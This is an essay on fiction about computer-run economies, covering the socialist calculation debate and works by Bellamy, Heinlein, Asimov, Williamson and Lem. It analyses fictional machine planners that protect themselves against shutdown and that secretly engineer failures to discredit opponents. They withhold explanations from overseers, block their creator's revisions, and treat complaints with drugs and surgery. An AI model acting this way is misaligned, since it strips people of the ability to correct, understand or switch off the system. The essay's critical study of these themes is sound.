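# Fiction about computer-run economies and benevolent machine planners

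## The planning problem and the first fictional planners

Fiction about planned economies describes societies in which a central authority, rather than a market, decides what people make, who does the work and who gets the product. In the best-known early example, from 1888, the authority is a body of officials with ledgers. From the 1940s, writers began giving some of these decisions to machines, many of them benevolent. Here, *machine planner* means a computer or artificial mind that makes any of these decisions.

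Any planner, human or mechanical, has five tasks. Suppose it has to supply a country with winter boots. It needs a goal, such as making as many pairs as possible or making sure nobody has cold feet. It needs information about how many people lack boots, what sizes they wear, and how much leather is in store. It has to calculate how to use the leather, because leather that goes into boots can't also go into harness. It has to put the plan into effect, which requires people to show up for work at the tannery. And when the boots come out in the wrong sizes, people need some way to make the planner change the plan. The sections below cover these tasks in roughly this order, discussing each through the fiction that develops it furthest.

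Economists have argued for a century over whether anyone can do all this for a whole country. They call the dispute the socialist calculation debate, and Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) date it from a 1920 essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises.

### The socialist calculation debate

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920) argues that a socialist state could not compare different ways of using coal, machine tools, half-finished parts, and other goods used in production. The state owns all of these, so nobody buys or sells them and they never acquire prices, which Mises thought were necessary for the comparison. People in his imagined commonwealth could still trade consumer goods. They receive coupons for these goods and swap them, as when a beer drinker trades away his soft drinks, and a limited kind of money can develop from the swapping.

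His example is a railway. A new line would make some transport cheaper, but it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. With prices, an accountant can add up the savings and the costs and compare the totals. Without prices, the accountant has two lists of unlike things and no way to total them. The state could still decide whether to build the line, but it would be guessing.

Many socialists proposed counting in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two goods, P and Q, made from a raw material that takes one hour of labour per unit to obtain. P needs two units of the material and eight hours of further work, while Q needs one unit and nine hours. Each takes ten hours in total, so a planner counting in hours treats them as equal. But P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce.

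Mises grants the planners a good deal in this argument. "The administration may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed," he wrote, and it would still have only half of what it requires, because it could not value the means of making them. So the problem would trouble a planner with perfect intentions and perfect knowledge of what people want. (He had a second complaint, about motive: the manager of a state enterprise has no stake in its profits, and so feels no pressure to improve it. That one concerns putting the plan into effect.)

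The essay appeared in English in 1935 in *Collectivist Economic Planning*, a collection of work by Pierson, Mises and others, edited by Mises's fellow Austrian Friedrich Hayek. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown in 1908 that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a system of simultaneous equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins answered that this was of no practical use, since nobody could solve thousands of equations at once.

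In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error, without calculating them in advance. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Households buy consumer goods in an ordinary market. State enterprises choose the cheapest mix of inputs and produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs, raising the price of coal when it runs short and lowering it when it piles up, until supply meets demand. Lange credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem, and proposed a statue of him in the Board's great hall. In 1940 Hayek asked what would make the enterprises' managers follow these rules honestly, and predicted that an army of controllers would be needed to check their calculations.

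Five years later, Hayek (1945) raised a deeper objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the facts a planner needs are never in one place, though he conceded that a planner who had them all would face a problem of pure logic. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Hayek argued that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences.

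In Hayek's account, prices get round this problem by conveying very little information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Users all over the world then economise on tin and turn to substitutes, and then to substitutes for the substitutes, though hardly any of them know or need to know what happened. Hayek added that even a single mind directing a small economy would have to give each scarce resource a number representing its importance. So by 1945 he and Lange agreed that a rational economy needs price-like numbers, but disagreed about where those numbers can come from.

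Lange returned to the subject at the end of his life. He had meanwhile chaired an economic council that advised the Polish government. *La praxéologie économique d'Oskar Lange* (Kowalik, 1966) records that he also presided over the Polish Cybernetics Society. The influence of cybernetics shows in his essay "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, two years after his death. Lange wrote that if he were answering Hayek and Robbins again, he would simply put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He saw the market as a kind of computer that works by feedback, as a thermostat does, adjusting prices until the errors disappear. But he considered it slow and prone to overshooting, which he blamed for business cycles, and thought it might never settle. Wrong prices also cost people money while the market corrects them, whereas a computer's intermediate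 errors stay inside the calculation.

Lange thought that some economies would be too complex for any computer, and that markets, through which socialist countries already sold consumer goods, would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He expected computers to be especially useful for planning long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to a future that the investment itself will change. Planners could choose an *objective function*, the quantity a plan is meant to maximize, and have the computer calculate "shadow prices" for scarce resources. This technique is central to Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*.

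Lange's essay addresses Hayek's objection that nobody can solve so many equations, which a fast enough machine does answer. It doesn't address his second objection, that nobody can write the equations down because the numbers they need are known to shippers and foremen rather than to the planner. Hayek's argument has a weakness too. It rests partly on the way statistics lump different things together, and a machine that kept a separate record of every sale would do this much less, although it would still miss a half-empty steamer that nobody had yet thought of filling.

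### Calculation, alignment and correction

All of this concerns whether a planner can work out a good plan. Whether it would want to and whether anyone could stop it are separate questions. People often confuse the three, and treat proof that a planner has enough computing power as proof that it can be trusted.

*Alignment* means the match between the planner's actual aims and what the people it serves want or need. In the boot example, a planner whose objective is the number of pairs has an alignment problem, because it might make only children's sizes, which take less leather, even if its arithmetic is flawless. A planner that cares only about keeping feet warm could still have Hayek's problem and send the boots to the wrong towns for lack of information. A faster computer would not solve either problem.

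*Correction* is people's ability to inspect, overrule, change or switch off the planner. It limits the damage from both kinds of failure if somebody notices in time. It can also do harm, since people may overrule a plan that was right. How much it matters depends on the other two. A planner that nobody can overrule has to be right about its aims from the start and stay right.

The phrase "want or need" in the definition of alignment combines two goals that conflict in much of this fiction. A planner that gives people what they ask for may behave very differently from one that gives them what is good for them, though both can claim to be benevolent.

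Novelists have a freedom here that Lange and Hayek lacked. They can stipulate that the calculation works and go straight to the rest.

### Bellamy's administrators

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) depicted a planned economy three decades before Mises wrote about the planning problem. Its narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000 to find that the nation has become the only employer. Every citizen receives the same yearly credit, on a card, to spend in public stores. The administration uses the stores' records of everything they hand out to estimate the coming year's demand. It passes the estimates to ten great departments of industry, which divide the work among their bureaus.

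Bellamy's best idea is a way to fill jobs without ordering anyone into the unpleasant trades. The administration shortens the hours in any trade that attracts too few volunteers and lengthens them where too many apply, until the number of volunteers matches the number needed. This is trial and error of Lange's kind, almost fifty years earlier, with hours of work in place of money prices. The book is much weaker on materials. Goods are priced mainly by the labour that went into them, so the calculation about P and Q applies directly.

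Bellamy partly explains the officials' good will by saying that they have no way to enrich themselves, since wages are equal and private business is gone. This rules out theft but not stubbornness or error, for which the book provides some checks. The administration may not stop making an article while people will still pay its cost, and it must produce a new one if enough citizens petition for it and guarantee to buy it. However, only people who have retired from the industrial army elect the president, so those still under its orders have no vote.

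### Heinlein's accounting machine

Robert Heinlein wrote his first novel, *For Us, the Living*, in late 1938 but could not sell it. Patterson, in his *Introduction* to the later *Beyond This Horizon*, calls the unsold book "Bellamy-socialist" and treats the later one as a second attempt at the same utopia. *Beyond This Horizon* began as a magazine serial in April 1942, under the pen name Anson MacDonald (Rubin 2012, *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 34*). Most of it concerns genetic selection, but Heinlein describes the machinery of the economy with some care in a few pages at the start.

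In the first chapter of Baen's edition, a game designer named Hamilton Felix visits his friend Monroe-Alpha Clifford, who runs a huge "integrating accumulator" for the government that takes in the commerce of two continents. When a child in Walla Walla breaks open a piggy bank to buy a toy, the shop's automatic clerk punches four holes in a roll of paper. The sale then passes through the accounts of the shop, its distributors and its suppliers and becomes an invisible fraction of the accumulator's quarterly result. This quarter's result calls for a 3.1 percent rise in the subsidy on retail sales and twelve more credits in every citizen's monthly allowance.

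These figures follow the rule that new money should match net reinvestment, so that the stock of money grows in step with the economy's real capacity to produce. Monroe-Alpha says that without this calculation, the old cycle of booms and panics would return. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Economics in Science Fiction* interprets the scheme as a cure for overproduction, a worry left over from the Depression, with the government issuing enough money for people to buy everything the economy makes.

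The accumulator is a machine planner only in a narrow sense. It helps set how much people can buy, while private firms decide what to make and how. Monroe-Alpha describes it as "merely an accounting machine, combined with an integrating predictor". Mises's problem doesn't arise because iron and machine tools already have market prices. Heinlein touches on the debate when Hamilton asks whether a collective system would be simpler, and Monroe-Alpha answers that complete socialism would need sound cost accounting just as much. Mises argued that socialism couldn't have such accounting.

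Correction is easy in this world. The Council of Policy may distribute the new wealth differently, and *A Heinlein Concordance* (Cowan, 2004) lists the Council, not the accumulator, as the body that sets the allowance. Monroe-Alpha reruns each problem the next day by a different method. Hamilton asks what would happen if he took an axe to every accumulator, and the answer is a few weeks of tedious hand calculation and some errors to smooth out afterwards. The weak point, if there is one, is Monroe-Alpha, who cares only about the procedure and passes the quarterly figures to his friend without looking at them.

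The accumulator has no will, so it can be neither benevolent nor malevolent. Heinlein still distinguishes what the system achieves from what people want from life. On his way in, Hamilton counts ninety-eight gloomy faces and seven happy ones, including a dog's. Monroe-Alpha objects to the sample size. The accumulator's punched paper could not have registered this gloom, though the novel never blames the machine for it and the plot soon looks elsewhere for the meaning of life.

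### The main works

- 1888: Edward Bellamy, *Looking Backward*. A national administration employs everyone and pays everyone alike.
- 1908: Alexander Bogdanov, *Red Star*. Communists on Mars match volunteers to jobs by statistics.
- 1942: Robert Heinlein, *Beyond This Horizon*. An accounting machine recommends how much new money to issue.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands". Robots with orders to keep people from harm leave them nothing to do.
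- 1950: Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict". Four Machines manage the world's economy.
- 1955 and 1958: Isaac Asimov, "Franchise" and "All the Troubles of the World". The giant computer Multivac gathers facts about everyone.
- 1962 and 1964: Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, *Noon: 22nd Century* and *Hard to Be a God*. Communist Earth prospers, and its agents work in secret on a poorer world.
- 1974: Ursula K. Le Guin, *The Dispossessed*. Anarchists on a barren moon use a computer to share out the work.
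- 1987 to 2012: Iain M. Banks, the Culture novels. Superintelligent Minds run a society without money.
- 1998: Ken MacLeod, *The Cassini Division*. A socialist Solar Union faces hostile posthuman minds.
- 2010: Francis Spufford, *Red Plenty*. Soviet economists try to plan by computer.

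## Asimov's Machines and the goal they were given

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines work out what nearly the whole world should produce, and their human superiors mostly pass the answers on. Heinlein's accumulator, by contrast, does a sum and leaves the decision to a council. The Machines also have a goal, which the accumulator lacked.

The Machines' goal comes from the Three Laws of Robotics, which govern the robots in Asimov's fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Roger Clarke, who has written about the Laws, dates them to 1940, when Asimov formulated them with the editor John W.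 Campbell. They first appeared in print in the story "Runaround".

Engineers in these stories build the Laws into the structure of a robot's "positronic" brain. In "Robbie", the first story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, a father assures his wife that a robot would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the book, are robots without bodies, so the Laws apply to them too, and most people in the story trust them for that reason. The Machines behave well because their makers gave them no choice, unlike Bellamy's officials, who had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

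### How the Machines run the economy

The story is set in 2052. The Earth's four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern) have joined in a federation, and each has its own Machine and a human Vice-Co-ordinator. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, heads the federation. Ching Hso-lin, who is responsible for the 1.7 billion people of the East, admits that his job is largely a sinecure and that the Machine does the work.

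The East lives largely on yeast, flavoured to pass for steak, milk or frozen fruit. It grows more than two thousand strains, many of which need their own mix of sugars, vitamins and amino acids, and public tastes keep changing. The Machine has to predict these changes and arrange for the right nutrients, along with the timber, steel and power needed to make them. It also recommends where to put factories, since transport costs too much if they are too far apart, and they stand half idle or ruin one another if they are too close together.

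People and mechanical devices check the data before it reaches the Machine, which rejects any figure that doesn't fit with the rest. Hiram Mackenzie, the Northern Vice-Co-ordinator, gives the example of an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. The Machine would not answer a farming question based on that figure. To fool it, somebody would have to invent a set of figures that agreed with one another and with all the data it already had.

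Mackenzie is just as clear about what the Machine can't take in. The cotton industry still employs buyers who pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, tease it apart, listen to it crackle and touch it with their tongues, then assign the cotton to one of about a dozen classes. No chemist knows exactly what they are testing, and the buyers can't explain it either, so there is no data to give the Machine. Mackenzie admires the Machines, but his point is close to the one Hayek had made five years earlier about the shipper and the foreman. Asimov's solution is to keep the buyers. In a less serious example, a Mexican project ran short of workers because there were too few women nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex.

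Company directors and engineers carry out the Machines' recommendations. The Machines cannot force them to, but people obey because the advice is better than their own judgement. Byerley says that the old quarrel about who should own the means of production has therefore lost its meaning, since any owner would use a factory in the same way. Mises would have objected that ownership gives machine tools and raw materials their prices. But companies in the story still compete, sell out and go bankrupt, so the Machines may have prices to work with, though Asimov doesn't say whether they do.

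### The errors

Byerley has noticed small failures that should be impossible, and he wants help understanding them from Susan Calvin, a robopsychologist at the company that makes the Machines.

World Steel has produced twenty thousand long tons too much. This is no more than a few days of world demand, so the surplus itself does little damage.

The Mexican Canal is two months late after a cave-in. Lincoln Ngoma, the Tropic Vice-Co-ordinator, remembers no deaths. Officials ran the data of the engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used, which did not allow for the effect of heavy rain on the cutting. Villafranca protested that he had faithfully followed the answer the Machine gave him the first time. He quit when his employers offered him a subordinate post.

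The mercury mines at Almaden, in Spain, which belong to a Northern company called Consolidated Cinnabar, have produced too little since the spring. Madame Szegeczowska, the European Vice-Co-ordinator, suspects that the company's directors haven't been consulting the Machine, though they told her they had. The company is now selling the mines to a group of Spaniards.

At Tientsin, the hydroponics plant has shut down several vats and laid off a few thousand workers. Ching blames the difficulty of forecasting demand for yeast. Workers who didn't want a different trade have gone to a new plant in Ceylon. He admits that waste in the East has risen roughly a hundredfold since the Machine's first years, from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one percent. But he points out that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold.

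Ching also mentions a case that Byerley hadn't asked about. Rama Vrasayana ran a plant that extracted iodine from brine, and it went into receivership when a more efficient plant opened in the same city. Such competition is normal, but Ching was surprised that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernize or merge. Vrasayana now works as an engineer in the new plant, with less responsibility and pay.

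Byerley eliminates the possible causes one at a time. Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's director of research, has told him that the Machines' circuits cannot be in error, and Mackenzie has told him that nobody can give them false data. That leaves disobedience, and Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity. It is a small association of powerful people, mainly Northerners, who resent being what they call the Machine's office boys. Its members include Villafranca, Vrasayana, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men involved with Consolidated Cinnabar. Byerley thinks they are sabotaging the economy to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and make anyone who takes an executive or technical job swear that they are not a member.

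### Calvin's explanation

Calvin tells him that the plan would fail because nobody can really disobey the Machines. When an executive departs from a recommendation, the Machine adds the departure to its data for the next problem. It learns how far and in which direction the executive tends to stray, and adjusts its advice to compensate. Suppose a steel director always produces a tenth more than the Machine recommends. If the world needs 110,000 tons, the Machine recommends 100,000, and the director produces the amount needed.

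If the Machines are this good, disobedience can't explain the surplus at World Steel. A Machine that had allowed for the directors' habits would have got the right tonnage anyway, so it must have let the surplus happen. Calvin's explanation of why it would do so has four steps:

1. The Machines work for all of humanity rather than for any one person. For them, therefore, the First Law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity", and they may not let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
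2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The likeliest cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake, and the Society is the only remaining threat to them.

The Machines have arranged small failures that discredit the Society's members and take away their influence. Vrasayana loses his factory, Villafranca his canal and Consolidated Cinnabar its mines. The directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry, or soon will. Byerley thought the Society was behind the disruption, but Calvin thinks the Machines are causing just enough of it to dislodge the Society.

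Byerley accepts the second and third steps in a sentence each, the third unwillingly, and Calvin offers no evidence for either. Her argument depends mostly on the first step, which is also the hardest to defend. Nobody in the story gives the Machines a new Law. Calvin infers one from the fact that they serve everyone, but a machine can serve everyone and still have a duty to each person separately.

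The compensation trick has a limit too, because it works only when disobedience is regular. A director who knew about it could follow the advice exactly in one quarter and ignore it in the next, and the Machine would have to predict the director's reaction to each possible recommendation. This would be much easier if the director had never heard of the trick, so the Machines have a practical reason for secrecy that Calvin doesn't mention.

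### From "a human being" to "humanity"

Replacing "a human being" with "humanity" in the First Law removes the protection it gave Vrasayana as an individual. The Machine can now take away his factory if enough other people benefit. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* notes that the Machines technically break the First Law here, "though for only very small values of *harm*".

Self-preservation also moves from the bottom of the Laws to the top. The original Laws require a robot to let people destroy it if they order it to. But if humanity can't do without the Machines, an order to switch them off is an order to harm humanity, and the First Law requires them to refuse. Their desire to survive comes from the goal of protecting people and a belief about how much people need them, even though nobody gave them that desire directly.

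The clause about inaction makes this more serious. A bare ban on doing harm would be satisfied by a machine that did nothing. The First Law also requires a robot to prevent harm, and when the thing it protects is the whole species, there is always more to prevent. Calvin follows this a long way. Perhaps, she says, people would be happier in a pastoral society with less culture and fewer people, or in complete urbanization, or in a caste system, or in anarchy. If so, the Machines must take them there, preferably without telling them, since people think that whatever they are used to is good and would resist. Byerley had described a system for matching supply with demand. By the end of the conversation, it is choosing what kind of civilization to have. (The narrower wording isn't safe either: Jack Williamson's humanoids, three years earlier, guard each individual so closely that nobody can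 do anything.)

Calvin says a Machine can't harm anyone "more than minimally", and can do even that only to save a greater number. That limit doesn't follow from the Law as she has just reworded it, which doesn't mention individuals. It is also hard to reconcile with what happened at the canal. If she is right, the Machine gave Villafranca a wrong answer that made part of the works collapse, and to stay within the limit it would have had to be very sure that nobody would be underneath. It then gave the right answer to the officials who checked, which made Villafranca look careless although he had been honest.

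### Why Byerley can't check

Byerley has already asked Silver to have the Machines inspected, and Silver said that no human could do it. Mathematicians designed a first positronic brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, used that to calculate another, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. This also weakens the guarantee of good will, because everyone assumes that the First Law came through all ten steps unchanged, but nobody can check.

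Then he had technicians give a Machine the original data about steel, its own recommendation and what had happened since, and ask it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought it might lack data, which he considered unlikely, or be unable to give an answer implying that it might harm a human being. Calvin thinks the Machine has an explanation but refuses to admit it, because people would be unhappy to learn that a computer was steering their future, and it isn't allowed to make them unhappy. On this reading, the Machines have more reason to withhold an explanation the more it would help people judge them.

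Comparing the four Machines wouldn't help much because, as Calvin says, each takes the others' results as data, so an imperfection in one spreads to all of them. The pattern of failures is also weak evidence, since members of the Society would do badly whether they ignored good advice or received bad advice. The Society recruits the heads of factories and industries, so finding members near several industrial failures isn't very surprising. Nobody connects the Tientsin plant with the Society, and Calvin leaves it out when she lists the Machines' targets. Either its lay-offs were a side effect of something else, or a Machine made an ordinary mistake, which everyone in the story has agreed it cannot do.

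Villafranca said that the Machine's first answer was different from its second. A copy of the first answer, kept where the Machine couldn't reach it, would have shown whether he was telling the truth. But Ngoma's officials tested his story by asking the Machine again, and Ngoma can't find the documents because, he says, his filing system "isn't worth a damn".

Byerley has only Calvin's judgement, which she calls a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier that evening she had told him that this experience was almost useless here, because she works by studying how the Laws interact in a robot's behaviour, and the Machines are too specialized to have personalities. She predicts that he will meet trouble at every turn if he moves against the Society. He could test that, but new policies often meet trouble for other reasons.

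### Wonderful or horrible

Byerley says "How horrible!" and Calvin replies "Perhaps how wonderful!", since war has become avoidable for ever. Readers have taken both sides. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, reads Calvin's reply as an early statement of Asimov's own view that central control is good because it makes people cooperate, "even against humanity's own inclinations". Reger cites a 1987 magazine editorial in which Asimov wrote that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully was bound to govern him, and that he would vote for the bureaucrat. The editorial is good evidence that Asimov liked large governments, but weaker evidence of his view of the Machines, because he was defending political unions run by people who can be removed from office.

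The website Asimov Reviews finds in the story both a "golden picture" of a world under the Three Laws and a sense of "ennui and helplessness" that spoils it. *I, Robot* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Asides, is gloomier, describing the story as the moment when mankind becomes redundant and the robots take over the Earth through the economy. It calls the Machines "the invisible hand made visible", compares them to the quantitative systems of modern finance, and doubts that any system could predict so much. Byerley's horror doesn't depend on this doubt about the Machines' competence, and would be greater if they never made a mistake. A March 2026 Deseret News article says that the Machines have decided they must control humanity to protect it, and that Asimov leaves readers to judge whether this is wonderful or horrible.

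The happy reading rests on one argument of Calvin's. When Byerley complains that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces that it didn't understand. Her argument has some merit, but droughts and slumps don't work against the people who try to prevent them, and people could study such forces and sometimes overcome them. Calvin says the Machines will deal with anyone who tries to stop them as they are dealing with the Society, so mankind can't escape their control, though it might have escaped those earlier forces.

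In the passage that introduces the story, Asimov reveals that Calvin believes Byerley was himself a robot. Nobody can prove it, because he had his body atomized when he decided to die. If she is right, the highest official who might have corrected the Machines wasn't human either, and he found her explanation horrible.

### Asimov's revisions

Asimov returned to the Machines in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), reprinted in *The Complete Robot*. The story is set more than a century after Calvin's death. Keith Harriman, research director at her old company, explains that the Machines solved the ecological problems that threatened society and then phased themselves out. They had reasoned that if they stayed they would become a crutch, which would harm human beings and so break the First Law.

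In the 1950 story, the same Law led the Machines to treat their own survival as the first condition of human welfare. The two stories are compatible if people needed the Machines for only a generation. But the change shows how little the Law settles by itself. Its effect depends almost entirely on what the Machines count as harm, and whether that includes human dependence on them. People also did not regain control by their own efforts, since the Machines decided when to go, just as they had decided everything else. Harriman thinks they chose wrongly, because their departure confirmed the public's fear that robots would replace people.

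In the rest of the story, robots reinterpret another term in the Laws, "human being". Harriman's company, which rents out its robots, wants people to use them on Earth, where children, criminals and fools will give them orders. It therefore builds a series called the Georges, which can judge whose orders deserve obedience. Two of them, George Nine and George Ten, conclude that they should obey the human being most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of outward form. Each then names the other as the best fit. The Laws now require them to protect and obey beings like themselves ahead of ordinary humans. George Ten has already persuaded Harriman to build small robot birds that eat fruit flies, knowing that people who get used to these will later accept robots of every sort, including the Georges.

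Asimov noted that he had followed the Three Laws strictly and still written "a Robot-as-Menace story". The Machines of 1950 reinterpret what they have to protect, while the George robots reinterpret who counts as human. Neither group breaks a Law, so nothing alerts people to the change.

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov finally wrote Calvin's version into the Laws as the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. It takes precedence over the other three. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a page that sets out the amended code, shows that the First Law now forbids a robot to injure a human being unless sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law.

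Two robots, Daneel and the telepathic Giskard, work out the new Law and must decide how to respond to enemies of Earth who plan to make the planet radioactive. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, Giskard stops one conspirator, Amadiro, from destroying the Earth but lets another, Mandamus, poison it slowly. He judges that a long decline will force people to leave and settle the galaxy, and that humanity will be better off for it. The harm is much greater than in the 1950 story, where such reasoning led to an engineer's demotion and a pay cut. Everyone on Earth will eventually lose the planet, so Calvin's assurance about minimal harm no longer holds.

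The decision destroys Giskard. According to Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw*, he believes in the Zeroth Law but can't point to humanity as he could point to a person, so he can't tell whether he has helped or hurt it. A robot that pulls someone out of a fire can see whether the person is alive, but Giskard has to weigh the loss of a planet against the lives of people who won't be born for thousands of years. Like Mises's railway accountant, he has no common unit for comparing them.

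Before he dies, he and Daneel imagine a science that would supply the numbers. This is psychohistory, the mathematics of large populations that Asimov had invented for his *Foundation* stories in the 1940s. It forecasts the course of whole societies but cannot predict what any one person will do. Reger recounts how, in those stories, a mutant it could not foresee, called the Mule, conquers the society whose success it had predicted.

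## Stories in which a benevolent instruction goes wrong

Asimov left open whether his Machines were wonderful or horrible, but other writers of the period were more critical of benevolent machines. In four stories published between 1947 and 1970, a machine runs an economy for reasons that sound kind, and people end up miserable, drugged or no longer people. The machines calculate correctly, and the harm comes from their goals or how they pursue them. Jack Williamson's robots have a goal that leaves out something people value, Stanisław Lem's machine takes its goal literally, Kurt Vonnegut's computer meets its goal but does harm that nobody measures, and Ira Levin's computer serves someone else's goal.

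### A goal that leaves something out

Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in John W. Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a rival shop staffed entirely by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. The shop window displays their instruction, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain, Humanoid Central, controls them all from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away.

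The humanoids take over the economy by contract. They offer every household a free trial, then ask the owners to sign over their property in exchange for complete service. Underhill refuses. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid tells him he no longer has to work, and a customer wants her money back. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, stops lending to him. Soon humanoids are working at the bank's desks, and the bank files for his bankruptcy. He tries selling toys, but the humanoids are giving toys away. They tear down the town's business premises to make parks, and put most of their own factories underground.

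At Underhill's home, the humanoids remove anything that could hurt anyone. The new doors have no knobs, and only a humanoid can work the bath taps, because somebody might try to drown. Underhill's wife, Aurora, loses her stove, her needles and her car, and then her novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. His son loses his football and skates. When Underhill sarcastically suggests wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is hard and has splinters, and offers plastic.

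The Directive works like an objective function that values safety but gives sweets no weight. A humanoid takes away Aurora's candy because "the slightest degree of overweight reduces life-expectancy". If sweets have no value, one extra minute of life is reason enough to ban them all. Somebody who valued both would allow some sweets despite the risk, but the humanoids have no reason to. The instruction to obey doesn't restrain them either, because they rank guarding people above obeying them, the same order as in Asimov's Laws.

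The humanoids do care about happiness, and say so often. This makes matters worse, because they have learned to produce it with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. Complaints are a planner's best evidence that its plan is bad, but the humanoids treat them as a medical condition and cure them. By the end Underhill is so frightened of brain surgery that he tells his humanoid driver he is perfectly happy. Central therefore receives only favourable reports, both from people who have been treated and from people who are afraid they will be.

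Williamson explains why the humanoids mean well. Their inventor, Sledge, is the old man who rents the apartment over Underhill's garage. Sixty years earlier, his research had made possible a war that killed almost everyone on Wing IV. He lost faith in human beings and decided to build machines that could save people from themselves. He was particularly pleased that Central could be "securely protected from any human meddling", because he thought human meddling was the danger.

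Sledge found out otherwise when a man carrying a screen that hid him from the humanoids got into his office and tried to kill him. The humanoids seized the man, operated on him, and returned him grinning and grateful. Sledge toured the planet to learn why anyone would hate him, and found people with nothing to do. He then tried to rewrite the Directive, and the humanoids stopped him. He had built in an order never to touch him, but they ranked it below protecting the Directive.

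In his last attempt, Sledge builds a device with Underhill's help to fuse the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas and destroy Central from a distance. It has no effect, because the humanoids had learned about shielding from the assassin's equipment. They had also known about the device from the start, and let Sledge finish it because they will need fusion power when heavy metals run short. They then remove his memories and tell Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour. From his hospital bed, Sledge remarks that "whoever did design them, they're pretty wonderful".

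Sledge knows what the Directive left out. He wanted to add the freedom to work, play, take risks and live with the consequences. But adding the word "freedom" would not settle much. It would presumably give Aurora back her stove, but what about laboratories, on a planet that research had already destroyed once? Somebody would have to decide how much danger a given freedom is worth, and change the answer when it proved wrong. Sledge needed a way to revise the Directive more than he needed a better one, and he had spent years making revision impossible. (The builders of the Massachusetts machine, in the Strugatskys' fiction, take fright and switch theirs off within minutes.)

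In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) points out that the Directive and the Three Laws are nearly the same rules, though Asimov expected them to improve life and Williamson expected them to end freedom. He also notes that the humanoids protect themselves without being told to, because they could not serve anyone if destroyed. Calvin uses the same reasoning about the Machines three years later. Stoddard reads both stories as arguments about the planned economy, with Asimov in favour and Williamson against, and compares the property assignments to the old socialist programme of expropriating the expropriators.

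The comparison fits the plot well but exaggerates the difference between Asimov and Williamson. Stoddard describes Asimov's robots as flawlessly obedient, but if Calvin is right, Asimov's Machines ruin people on purpose and won't explain why. In a later appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard says more carefully that Williamson was looking at Asimov's own vision from a different angle.

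In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story in the shadow of the atomic bomb, thinking of inventions made with the best intentions. He connected it only much later with his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib too long. He had felt trapped by people he loved and so could not hate.

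Campbell urged Williamson to write a sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), in which people have psychic powers to use against the robots. It is unclear whether this counts as a remedy. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the original. Stoddard thinks the ending can be read as favouring the humanoids, but can't tell whether Williamson meant that sincerely or as grim irony.

### A goal taken literally

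The humanoids did what Sledge wanted for a while, but Lem's machine follows its instructions and still does something nobody could have wanted.

The twenty-fourth voyage of Ijon Tichy, the space traveller in Lem's *The Star Diaries*, concerns the Phools, whose assembly, the Plenum Moronicum, appoints a machine as ruler. They give it all power so that it can bring harmony to the planet and prevent mass unemployment. The machine turns them into shiny discs and arranges them in pleasant patterns. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* traces the story to a Polish collection of 1954 and gives "Phools" as an alternative English title.

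This technically succeeds, because discs don't quarrel or look for work. The unemployment rate is the number of people seeking jobs divided by the number in the labour force, so a planner can reduce it by finding jobs or by getting rid of the people who want them. The Phools meant the first, but they didn't say so because no Phool would have thought of the second. Blackwell's describes the machine as ruthless, but a machine with no feelings about Phools would produce the same result.

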